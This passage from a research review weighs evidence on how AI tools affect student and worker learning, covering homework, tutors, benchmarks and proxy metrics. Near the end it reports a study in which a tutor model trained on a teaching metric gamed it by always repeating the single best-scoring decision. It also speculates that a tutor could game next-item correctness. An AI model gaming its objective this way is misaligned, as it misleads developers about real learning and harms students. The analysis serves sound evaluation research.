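Outside experts set and mark the entrance exams, which determine the high school or university a student can attend. Across all adopters, the loss on these exams was only 5 to 7%. The losses of 24% and 18% apply to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier.

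Strömberg and colleagues argue that the loss builds slowly because entrance exams cover several years of material. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of that material, whereas the monthly exams mainly test recent lessons. They conclude that short studies, which make up most of the research, systematically understate the long-run loss.

The reasoning is sensible, but the entrance exams provide weaker evidence than the monthly exams. Students sit each entrance exam only once, so the researchers had no earlier results to check for parallel trends. They used a monthly exam from just before adoption as the baseline instead. Everyone sat the entrance exams in June 2025, so only the few students who had started by June 2023 had used AI for two years. The estimates therefore can't fully separate the effect of longer use from the effect of being an early adopter.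 On the monthly exams, students who started in October 2022 had roughly the same losses over time as later starters, which is some reassurance that early adopters weren't unusual.

Short trials can also overstate early harm. The Turkish students did worse on an exam the same day, while the Chinese students lost little in their first month. The researchers suggest that the Turkish chatbot made outsourcing easy because it already contained the homework problems, whereas the Chinese students took months to learn how to outsource their work to general-purpose tools. If so, a one-day trial could overstate the harm in the first weeks of ordinary use and still understate the harm later.

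The loss may also be shrinking. The loss five months after adoption fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students and teachers had adapted. A student starting now might lose less than the early adopters did, regardless of how long the study runs.

### Fast homework and poor exams

Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of the loss to outsourcing. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished faster than that, and 50% took less than 45 minutes. These fast workers got homework marks about as high as chatbots get on similar questions, but very low exam marks. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long, and better on homework.

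Copying is the obvious explanation when AI users finish faster than any non-user and get better marks. It is less clear that slower users did as well on exams as they would have without AI, though Henkel interprets the results as showing that around one in five students used AI without a drop in exam scores. A student who would have spent 64 minutes on homework without AI and now spends 55 is compared with non-users who spend 55. Among non-users, those who spend less time on homework do worse on exams, so the student's score could have dropped and still match theirs. After six months of AI use, nobody spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment, so AI seems to have reduced effort even among the most diligent students.

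The time saved is also too small to explain the fall in exam marks by itself. Adopters spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on homework, out of 42 to 44 hours of classes and homework. Their study time fell by about 6%, while their exam marks fell by 20%. Students may learn more from an hour of homework than from an hour of lessons, because homework makes them recall and apply what they have heard, and students who outsource their weekend assignments probably outsource other work too. Alternatively, students who had stopped caring about school may have both rushed their homework and failed their exams. The researchers caution against treating the link between homework time and exam marks as causal.

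High achievers lost more than weak students (24% versus 16%), and lower-secondary students lost more than older ones (24% versus 17%). Teachers told the researchers that older students did more of their work under supervision and had less freedom to use AI.

### Problems that are easy to paste

Researchers can also study AI without randomizing it by comparing types of problem instead of types of student. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths practice website that more than four million students use each year. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but they can't easily do that with a graph problem, which requires them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

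The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare time spent on word problems and graph problems before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This should mostly cancel out changes in the website, the students or the curriculum that affect both types equally. Over the next 11 quarters, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% among high-school students and 27% among college students. It fell by only 9% in middle school and did not detectably change in grade 5, where children have less freedom to use chatbots. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the typical time per word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three.

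Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so that trend can't explain the later fall in relative time. On college placement tests, the relative time spent on word problems fell by 12% when the tests were unsupervised but didn't change when they were proctored, so students had not simply become faster at word problems.

Rismanchian and colleagues measured learning with questions that the website had added at random to the placement tests. Students usually took these tests after a period of practice.

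| Placement test | Responses | Change in odds of a correct answer (word problems relative to graph problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Proctored | 6,698 | −25% |
| Unsupervised | 3,223 | +85% |

Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A student who gets 80% of word problems right has odds of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Cutting those odds by 25% gives 3, or 75% right, a loss of about five percentage points. FutureEd equates the 25% with a fall from 80% to 60% correct, but that fall would cut the odds from 4 to 1.5, a drop of more than 60%.

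The estimate is also imprecise despite the millions of practice records, because it comes from about 300 responses a quarter. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. For the student who started at 80%, that is a loss of from less than one to 11 percentage points.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could plausibly lower results on supervised tests and raise them on unsupervised ones. AI is the most likely explanation, but two causes together could produce the same pattern. If students had become weaker readers since the pandemic, they would do worse on word problems than on graph problems in a supervised test. Using chatbots during unsupervised tests would then be enough to reverse that result, even if practising with AI did no harm. The test records begin only in mid-2020, so they can't show what was normal before the pandemic.

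The researchers could not see whether anyone used AI. The practice records and the tests come from different groups of students, so the researchers could not tell whether the students who rushed their practice later did badly on the tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

### Two problems a week

Observational studies can also make AI look helpful. Barshay reports that about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access in 2025–26 to Goblins, a maths practice website whose AI tutor can talk and draw on a whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Half the students reached that level, far more than the usual 5%, though only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week.

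Motivation could explain the whole difference. A student who keeps up with two extra problems a week probably works harder in other ways too. Teachers also decided who got the problems, so some of the gain may come from having a teacher who sets regular practice and checks it. But teachers were encouraged to use Goblins with struggling students, which could make the gain look smaller than it was if the comparison didn't fully account for it.

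The size of the gain is another reason for doubt, since 0.11 SD would be remarkable for so little practice. The company estimates that two problems take about five minutes, so the 50 or so problems needed to qualify would take about two hours over the year. Many Goblins users did more than the minimum, but in the second year of the Tennessee trial, students practised for 10.8 hours on Khan Academy and gained 0.084 SD.

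Goblins nevertheless advertises 0.24 SD for two problems a week as an effect of the product. That is more than twice the figure Barshay reports. The non-profit that commissioned the study is more careful and hopes to fund a randomized trial of Goblins. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Accelerate promises a synopsis of every evaluation in its programme, including those with disappointing results.

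Self-selection probably exaggerates the contrast between Goblins and the Chinese chatbots. Keen students do more practice than required, which makes a practice tutor look better. Students who have lost interest are more likely to have a chatbot do their homework, which makes chatbots look worse.

### Agreement and conflict with the trials

The observational studies agree with several trials, including those in Turkey and Munich, that AI can improve the work students hand in without improving what they can do alone. Time spent working may help to explain why other trials found gains. At Middlebury, students with ChatGPT studied for about as long as those without it and learned more. In the trial of fractions practice in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that students with an AI tutor worked more slowly but correctly answered a larger share of the questions they reached, whereas students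 in China and on ALEKS rushed their homework. Rismanchian told FutureEd that using AI as a good tutor should increase the time students spend on a problem.

The observational studies and the experiments conflict most clearly on the size of the effect. Even the Chinese maths loss of 0.84 SD is nearly twice the largest loss in Liu, Christian and colleagues' experiments (0.45 SD). The 14 experiments that Contractor and Reyes pooled found gains on average, as did the Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low.

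Some of the gap is expected because the trials gave students a particular tool for a particular task, often for an hour or less, while the Chinese students could outsource homework in every subject for months. Strömberg and colleagues add that these students could get AI tutoring tools cheaply or free, but most chose general chatbots that gave quick answers. A trial in which a well-designed tutor helps students doesn't contradict that. But the subject pattern, the unusually steady marks of non-users and the small cut in study time cast more doubt on the size of the Chinese students' loss than on its direction.

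If ordinary chatbot use lowers exam marks, it affects what new trials measure. In a county where 80% of students already use AI, most of a trial's comparison group would be using it at home. A new tutor could then raise scores by keeping students away from the chatbots they would otherwise have used, even if it taught no better than a textbook.

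## Ratings, product metrics and benchmarks against measured learning

Testing students without assistance weeks after a tutoring session is slow and expensive, so developers often use quicker measures, such as student ratings, accuracy on the next question, or expert marks for the tutor's replies. A few studies collected one of these measures as well as an unassisted test. Students' ratings missed both gains and losses in learning. Accuracy on the next question was a better guide, though the evidence is limited. Experts clearly preferred some AI tutors to others, but students who used the preferred tutors did not learn detectably more.

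### What students think they learned

After each exam in the Turkish trial, students rated how well they had done, from "very poorly" to "excellent". GPT Base students scored 0.19 SD lower than the comparison group but rated themselves about the same (a difference of −0.02, where 1 is roughly one SD of ratings). GPT Tutor students scored no better than the comparison group but rated themselves 0.13 higher. Bastani and colleagues also asked students how much they had learned from the session, and neither group's answers differed significantly from the comparison group's.

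Students with better grades the year before gave themselves higher ratings, by about 0.28 for each standard deviation of grades. The ratings therefore partly reflected which students were doing well, but not which tool had helped them. A developer who noticed that students who rated themselves highly also got high marks could easily conclude, wrongly, that the tool with the higher ratings taught more.

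In the survey, students also reported how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Base students would give up 2.2 minutes more than the comparison group, and GPT Tutor students 3.7 minutes more. Their willingness was reasonable, since the AI would probably have raised their marks, but it measures demand for help rather than learning.

At Middlebury, access to ChatGPT raised students' test scores by 7.2 percentage points but made no detectable difference to their ratings of their own knowledge (−0.10 points). The comparison group's self-rating rose from about 1.6 to 4.8 out of 10 during the study session. Because self-ratings can be too high or too low, developers can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

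After the test a week later, Contractor and Reyes also asked students to estimate how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students then made the same two estimates for other students. The difference between each pair of estimates is the effect they thought AI had.

| Who answered | Predicted effect of AI on own score | Predicted effect on others' scores |
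|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | +25.5 points | +14.2 points |
| Students with AI | +3.0 points | +11.2 points |
| *Measured effect* | *+3.9 points* | *+3.9 points* |

A lottery decided who had AI, so the gap between 25.5 and 3.0 is unlikely to come from differences between the students. Having access for one session changed what they believed. Unfamiliarity with chatbots can't explain the overestimate either, because more than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI. The students without AI may have imagined the help they had missed, and some may have imagined having AI during the test. If a school asks students how much an AI tutor would help them before they have tried it on their own coursework, their estimates may be several times too high.

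Experience may not correct these beliefs. The students who were nearly right about themselves expected other students to gain 11.2 points. If they had learned the true effect from experience, they should have predicted about the same gain for everyone. They may have given lower estimates for themselves because they were reluctant to credit ChatGPT with their own right answers, and around 30% of them had never used the account. The Turkish students overrated their exam performance only minutes after using GPT Tutor, and experienced programmers have misjudged AI's effect on their speed even after weeks of using it.

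Walker and colleagues find that AI often improves students' experience without improving their results. In one of the studies they review, Henze and colleagues (2026) had 50 student teachers in Germany analyse physics data with either a GPT-4o chatbot or Excel. The chatbot users enjoyed the work more and thought the method was more effective, but their learning gains did not differ significantly from those of the Excel users. Gardella and colleagues (2026) had 22 programmers work with either GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or a human partner. Copilot improved their code and made the work feel less demanding, but did not improve what they could do alone about a week later.

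Studies this small can detect a large difference in enjoyment but miss a useful difference in learning. If Henze and colleagues' groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval around their learning effect would extend more than 0.5 SD in each direction. The true effect could be as large as the average effect of human tutoring.

In a larger study from the same review, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Half got the right answer and an explanation immediately, while the other half first got encouragement and hints. The students who got hints first felt more encouraged and more independent, and reported more mental effort, but they scored lower on the test afterwards. A developer who chose by student ratings, or who assumed that more effort means more learning, would have picked the version that led to lower test scores.

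### Getting the next question right

Khan Academy's main measure of Khanmigo's quality in practice exercises is next-item correctness, described in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026). It is the share of correct answers when students use Khanmigo during an exercise and then try another question in the same exercise and sitting. Only questions attempted without going back to Khanmigo count, so the metric is a very short unassisted test.

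Khan Academy also gets results on this metric in one or two weeks, by randomly assigning most conversations to one version of Khanmigo or another. It ran more than 40 experiments in five months and reports that next-item correctness rose by 10% in total.

The individual gains are small and uncertain. Giving Khanmigo information on how well a student had mastered the prerequisite skills, with instructions to review the weak ones, raised next-item correctness by 2.7% (±2.5). Adding the student's recent attempts raised it by 3.4% (±3.8). Udeshi and colleagues list that second result as significant, but its interval includes zero. If the 10% total is the sum of the changes that looked good enough to keep, it is probably too high, because some of them will have looked good by luck.

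One experiment shows why the number of messages is a worse measure. Khan Academy cut back the guidance that a separate maths-checking program passed to Khanmigo. Khanmigo then gave away the final answer 86% less often, and conversations became 8% longer. But a measure of whether students were thinking through the problem rather than asking for the answer fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues suspect that students asked for answers more often because they had stopped getting them. Some of the extra messages were probably repeated requests.

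None of these experiments can show whether a gain on the next question lasts. Even a test the following week wouldn't help much, because the same student can get different versions of Khanmigo from one conversation to the next.

Oreopoulos and colleagues measured both in their Tennessee trial of practice in fractions and other maths. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school students in 20 schools practised for one class period on NUMI, a website built for the research. The researchers randomized who got the AI tutor, who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, and which of two topics each student practised. The four-question test a week later covered both topics, so each student also answered questions on one they had not practised.

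| What changed | Effect during practice | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Three-in-a-row rule, without AI | +28.7 points in the share who got three in a row right | About zero |
| AI tutor, for students under the rule | +8.5 points in the chance of a right answer after a mistake | +3.1 points on the practised question (p = 0.065) |

The three-in-a-row rule is the clearest example of a failed proxy measure. Students under the rule did 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and spent 6.7 more minutes on it, and far more of them reached the target. But a week later they showed no better understanding of the material than students without the rule, so reaching the target does not seem to have been a good measure of understanding.

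Luck may explain part of the failure. A student with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has a 12.5% chance of getting the first three right. Over ten questions, the chance of getting three in a row at least once is about 51%. Making students answer more questions therefore produces more streaks, even if they learn nothing.

Accuracy after a mistake was a better guide to later learning. A week later, students who had used the AI tutor got the practised question right 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.0% for those without it, and there was almost no difference on the matching question from the other topic. Walker and colleagues call the gain on the practised question significant, but it is borderline, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 6 points. If real, the gain would be worthwhile, since practising on NUMI with neither AI nor the rule improved performance on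 that question by only about 4 points. The practice measure seems to have correctly indicated a benefit but made it look much larger than it was a week later.

NUMI's measure differs slightly from Khan Academy's because NUMI students could also get a hint on the next question, so part of the 8.5 points is assisted performance. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that these hints explain most of the improvement between the first question and the second. Between the second and the third, 5.9 of the 9.4 points remained after a cautious adjustment.

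Khan Academy avoids this problem by leaving out questions on which students go back to Khanmigo, but this exclusion can raise next-item correctness even when students know no more than before. If a new version makes students more willing to ask for help with hard questions, those questions drop out of the metric and the easy ones remain. The metric also depends on who is using the site. It improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, which Udeshi and colleagues attribute to more motivated students practising in the holidays.

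Next-item correctness also leaves out students who never ask for help. Suppose that Khanmigo raises the chance of getting the next question right by 6 points when students use it, and that they use it after 17% of their mistakes, roughly as the median student did in the two-year trial. The average gain after a mistake is then:

6 × 0.17 ≈ 1 point

Doubling Khanmigo's benefit for its users would have little effect on students as a whole. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders have called the tool "a non-event" for most students.

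### How benchmarks score teaching

Tutor benchmarks leave out real students. TutorBench (2025) gives a model a conversation that experts wrote while playing a student, and a second language model marks the reply against a checklist made for that conversation. According to *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), AI-for-Education.org tests models on pedagogy exams, which measure what a model knows about teaching, not how it teaches. MathTutorBench has separate tasks for solving problems and for teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, notes that scores on the two do not rise together, so a model that gets better at maths may not get better at tutoring.

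*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compared replies from models, expert tutors and novice tutors to the same student mistakes. The strongest models came close to the experts in pedagogical quality on average, while Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, did about as badly as the novices.

*StudentBench*, the study of tutoring for the GRE, collected expert ratings and measured learning gains. Fifty-one experienced GRE tutors compared pairs of lesson plans, with their practice problems, without knowing which model had written them. Most models got clearly different scores, and Anthropic's Opus models scored particularly well. In a separate part of the study, students took a 27-question test, spent an hour with a tutor and took a second test without help. Those with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than students who had watched unrelated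 videos. But there was no detectable difference in gains among the 12 AI tutors compared (p = 0.755).

This doesn't show that the expert ratings are worthless. Each tutor had only about 160 sessions, and students' gains varied widely, with an SD of about 16 points. The margin of error for a comparison between two tutors is therefore roughly:

1.96 × 16.4 × √(1/160 + 1/160) ≈ 3.6 points

That is more than half of the 6-point benefit of having an AI tutor at all. The study could have missed a noticeable advantage for the tutors that experts preferred. The second test also came straight after the session, so it could not have shown any advantage in what students remembered later.

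Benchmarks can also miss things that matter to students, such as reply speed. GPT-5.4 mini took about 2 seconds to reply, and GPT-5.5 Pro took 31. In the maths sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more right gained more on the test. The researchers suspect that this helps explain why some models with poor teaching scores still produced good gains. However, the researchers did not randomise reply speed, and the pattern did not hold in the verbal sessions. The count of correct practice answers also depends on the accuracy of the tutor's answer key. Students disputed the key on about 11% of the maths problems they answered with GPT-5.4 mini, though the students may often have been wrong.

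*StudentBench* also scored the conversations, using six automatic rules based on research about good teaching. A session got credit for each element that appeared at least once, which favours long sessions and talkative tutors. Models from the same company had similar scores, and the score ranges of different companies did not overlap. This may reflect the conversational style each company trains into its models more than how well the models teach.

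*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) separates whether a tutoring prompt changes the help students get from whether that change improves learning. Benchmarks can measure only the first. Some AI developers have started to measure the second. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team looked at how students did on the first question of the next topic. Handshake AI, the company behind *StudentBench*, used an unaided test. Both measures are better evidence of learning than a benchmark score, but neither shows what students remember weeks later.

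### When a proxy can replace the later test

Showing that students who do well on a proxy measure also do well later isn't enough to justify the measure, though developers often defend one this way. Suppose a class has weaker and stronger students, and each kind practises either with or without a tutor.

| | Practice score without tutor | Later exam | Practice score with tutor | Later exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
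| Weaker students | 40 | 40 | 60 | 35 |
| Stronger students | 80 | 80 | 100 | 75 |

Practice scores predict exam scores perfectly within each group, but the tutor raises practice scores by 20 points and lowers exam scores by 5. A forecast of the tutor's effect based on the pattern among students without it would predict a 20-point gain in exam scores.

The forecast fails because part of each practice score with the tutor is the tutor's work. In general:

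effect on later score = b × effect on proxy + effect by other routes

Here b is how much the later score rises when the proxy rises by one point because the student has learned more. In the example, b is 1, so the effect by other routes must be −25, perhaps because students copied answers and missed the practice. A proxy can stand in for the later test only if it captures nearly all the ways the tool affects learning, and it must do so for the new tool as well as the older ones on which researchers checked it.

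A proxy that passes this test can still fail once developers start training a model to score well on it. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), from Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, describes a metric that scored each of a tutor's teaching decisions against the learner's situation. The researchers used it to correct a model's weakest cases through further training. Thirty-one trained educators, who did not know which results came before the correction and which after, rated the corrected tutor worse. The metric averaged separate scores for each decision, so the model could maximise it by repeating the single best-scoring decision, and it did so in every case.

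Suppose asking a guiding question scores 0.9 and showing a worked example scores 0.8. A tutor that only asks questions would average 0.9 and beat one that alternates between the two, which would average 0.85, even though real students may need both. Some pupils in the Eedi trial lost patience with LearnLM's constant questions.

Next-item correctness could go wrong in the same way. A tutor trained to maximise it might coach students on the exact form of the next question, which would help them briefly but teach them little.

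The best way to validate a proxy is to run trials of many different tools, measure both the proxy and the later outcome, and check whether the tools that improve the proxy more also improve the outcome more. Khan Academy's experiments could provide some of this evidence if it assigned students rather than conversations to each version and asked them one more question a week later. But the effects of its usual changes are too small to check one at a time. Suppose a change raises next-item correctness by 2 points and about a third of that gain remains after a week, roughly the proportion in the NUMI experiment. Reliably detecting the remaining 0.7 points with a single question would take nearly 80,000 students in each group. It would be easier to start with versions that differ a lot, such as one that gives full answers and one that gives only hints.

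## Trials with working adults

Software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI help finished only about two minutes sooner than developers without it, and they scored 0.74 SD lower on a quiz taken without AI. In other studies of working adults, part of the benefit of AI remained when people worked without it, at least for some groups. The main studies are randomized trials, except one of customer-support agents, which followed a company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant.

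### Learning a new programming library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers through a crowd-work website and paid each a flat $150. All had used Python for more than a year and had tried AI coding assistants, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as they could, then gave them a 14-question quiz on Trio to complete without AI.

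The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the comparison group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true time saving was probably a little larger, because four of the 26 comparison developers ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

The comparison group scored 4.15 points higher on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, as does Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% and 67%, but its chart shows about 65% for the comparison group, which fits the 4.15 points better. Because the trial had so few people, the 95% confidence interval around the loss of 0.74 SD runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD. AI probably reduced what these developers learned, but the trial can't show by how much.

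The pilot studies show how easily such a trial can go wrong. In the first two, a quarter to a third of the comparison group used AI even though the rules forbade it, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another website and checked screen recordings. In a later pilot with 20 people, the AI group scored 1.7 SD lower on the quiz and finished clearly faster. The time difference arose partly because the comparison group got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main trial.

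The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Shen and Tamkin suggest that fixing errors without AI taught the comparison group how Trio works, which Bjork's theory of desirable difficulties would predict. The comparison group also felt that they had learned more, so in this trial people's impressions of their own learning at least matched the direction of the measured difference.

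The researchers watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they worked.

| Main use of AI | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
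| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The developers in the top three rows averaged 33%, and those in the bottom three averaged 69%, slightly above the comparison group. The 86% is the average of only two people. The researchers labeled patterns high-scoring or low-scoring after seeing the scores, which guarantees some gap between them. The developers also chose how to use the AI, and those who kept asking it to fix their code may have done so because they were struggling, since they were the slowest as well as the lowest-scoring.

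This trial weakens the idea that the Middlebury students gained from ChatGPT because their topics were new to them. Trio was new to these developers too, and they learned less when they used the same model.

Instructions and incentives may matter more. Contractor and Reyes told the Middlebury students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded them for correct answers. The developers in the Trio trial knew a quiz was coming, but they were told to hurry and earned the same fee whatever they scored. About two-thirds of the AI users in that trial had the AI write code, but only 36% of the ChatGPT users at Middlebury had it write any of their essay. Many jobs are more like the Trio trial, because employers usually set deadlines for finishing work rather than for learning.

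### Senior and junior patent lawyers

Participants took the Trio quiz right after working with the library for at most 35 minutes. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed patent lawyers for three months. A computer randomly assigned individual lawyers, about two to the AI group for every one to the comparison group, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025). The AI group got a drafting assistant for their daily work and training in how to use it, so the trial measures the effect of both together. Outside experts scored the work without knowing who had used AI.

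Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports a trial with 133 lawyers at 11 US firms, 91 of whom completed it. Drafts written with AI were 0.34 SD better than the comparison group's after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90 days.

On day 90, the lawyers also edited draft patents without AI. A Korean forum summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that senior lawyers in the AI group did 0.45 SD better than seniors in the comparison group. Juniors (less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, although they had gained more than the seniors on the drafts written with AI. The assistant therefore narrowed the gap between juniors and seniors while they used it, but may have widened it when they worked alone.

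Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence", as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, reports. The warning is sensible, but the trial provides little evidence about juniors. Only 24 of them did the unassisted task, seven of them in the comparison group. Without any adjustment for earlier scores, the standard error of the difference between 17 people and seven is about:

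√(1/17 + 1/7) ≈ 0.45 SD

The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.9 SD in each direction, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. The result for seniors is firmer, but about a third of the lawyers dropped out, and Google supplied the tool, paid for the trial and employs six of the seven researchers.

The unassisted task also differed from the assisted one. Lawyers with an AI assistant probably spend more time correcting drafts and less time writing them, so three months with the tool may have been good practice for an editing test. Senior lawyers would have benefited more from that practice if they already knew what a good patent looks like. The editing test doesn't measure whether either group became better or worse at writing a patent from scratch.

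Inexperienced people can sometimes learn while using AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomized trial at the University of Minnesota in which law students who used AI early in a piece of legal analysis did better later, even without it. Midwest Frontier AI reports that the trial had about 100 students and that the other group also had AI, but only for a final edit. The trial therefore compares early use with late use and can't show how either compares with no AI.

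### Gains that remained

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized online experiment with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. On a business problem, the more educated participants outperformed the less educated by 0.55 SD without AI and by 0.14 SD with it. Everyone then did a follow-up exercise without AI. People with no education beyond secondary school kept some of their gains, and earlier AI use did not make either group do worse. However, the gap between the groups reappeared, so AI had mostly helped the less educated do the task without giving them the skills of the more educated.

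Cruces and colleagues also found that heavy users of the AI did well on the first task regardless of effort. On the follow-up, heavy users did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the first task. This resembles the difference between developers who asked the AI questions about Trio and those who had it write their code. It also has the same weakness, because people chose how hard to work.

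Learning may not always require effort. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, argue that AI can teach by supplying good examples at the moment people need them. In their randomized experiment, people who practised writing cover letters with AI put in less effort but wrote better letters without it afterwards. The developers may have learned less from the code they were given because a working Trio program doesn't show a reader why it works, whereas a cover letter is short and its strengths are easy to see and copy.

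*Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and more than three million chats at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues on average, and the least experienced agents gained the most.

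This study compared agents who already had the assistant with those who did not have it yet, using a difference-in-differences method like the one in the Chinese homework study. It did not randomize access across the workforce. The assistant sometimes failed unexpectedly, which made it possible to measure how agents performed without it. Agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. This suggests they had learned from its suggestions, though an outage is too short to show what they would remember after months without the tool.

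### Wrong about speed, and about laboratory work

Researchers can also misjudge assisted performance if they rely on users' impressions or on the scores of AI models. The best-known example is a randomized trial from early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Contractor and Reyes report that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

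The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment missed much of the benefit. AI models have also improved a great deal since then. The first trial remains relevant because it showed that experienced people misjudged the effect of a tool on their own work by about 40 percentage points.

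Tests of AI models can mislead in a similar way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly on computer-based biology tests, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory, in two groups with similarly little laboratory experience. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly change how many of them completed a core set of tasks.

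The trials involved different people and different tasks, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and written advice may help less with these than with answering questions on a screen. Few people in either group completed the full set of tasks, so Hong and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. Newer models might also help more.

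### Does unassisted skill matter at work?

The case for measuring what people can do without AI is less obvious at work than in school, where building that ability is usually the point of the lesson. A client pays for a good patent, whether or not the lawyer could have written it alone. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta say that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests. A firm that rejected an AI drafting assistant because juniors learned nothing from it might be giving its clients worse patents.

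Judging a tool by performance with it assumes that it will be available. Suppose a tool improves people's work by 10 points when they have it, but lack of practice makes their work 15 points worse when they don't. If they have the tool for a share *a* of their work, the average change is:

10 × *a* − 15 × (1 − *a*)

The tool improves the average as long as people have it more than 60% of the time, and most office software is available far more often than that. But the average is misleading if the work people do without the tool matters most. A lawyer who must answer a judge's questions in court may need to understand the patent without asking an assistant.

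It also assumes that the tool makes few serious mistakes, or that someone catches them. Suppose 5% of an assistant's drafts contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 80% of these errors misses one in 1% of all drafts, and a reviewer who catches half misses one in 2.5%. If the assistant improves until only 0.5% of its drafts have a serious error, those figures fall to 0.1% and 0.25%. The reviewer's skill then matters less for each draft, though it could still matter a lot if one bad patent costs millions.

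Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test the skills needed to supervise AI-written code. They left out questions that required writing code, because a developer can easily fix syntax with AI or a web search, and tested whether people could understand code and find errors in it. That is a better choice than testing everything people once did by hand. But a developer checking AI-written code at work would usually have AI to help, so fewer errors may get through than an unassisted score suggests. The score matters even less where automatic tests catch most errors.

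The case for measuring unassisted skill is strongest for people who are still learning their job. A junior lawyer writes a draft for the client, but writing it is also training for harder work later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the usage data that companies collect are far better at showing the use of existing skills than the formation of new ones. A law firm could see its juniors' drafts improve every month without knowing whether any of the juniors were becoming able to do a senior's job. This matters less if AI will soon do the senior's job too, but that is a prediction about future tools, which no trial of a current tool can test.

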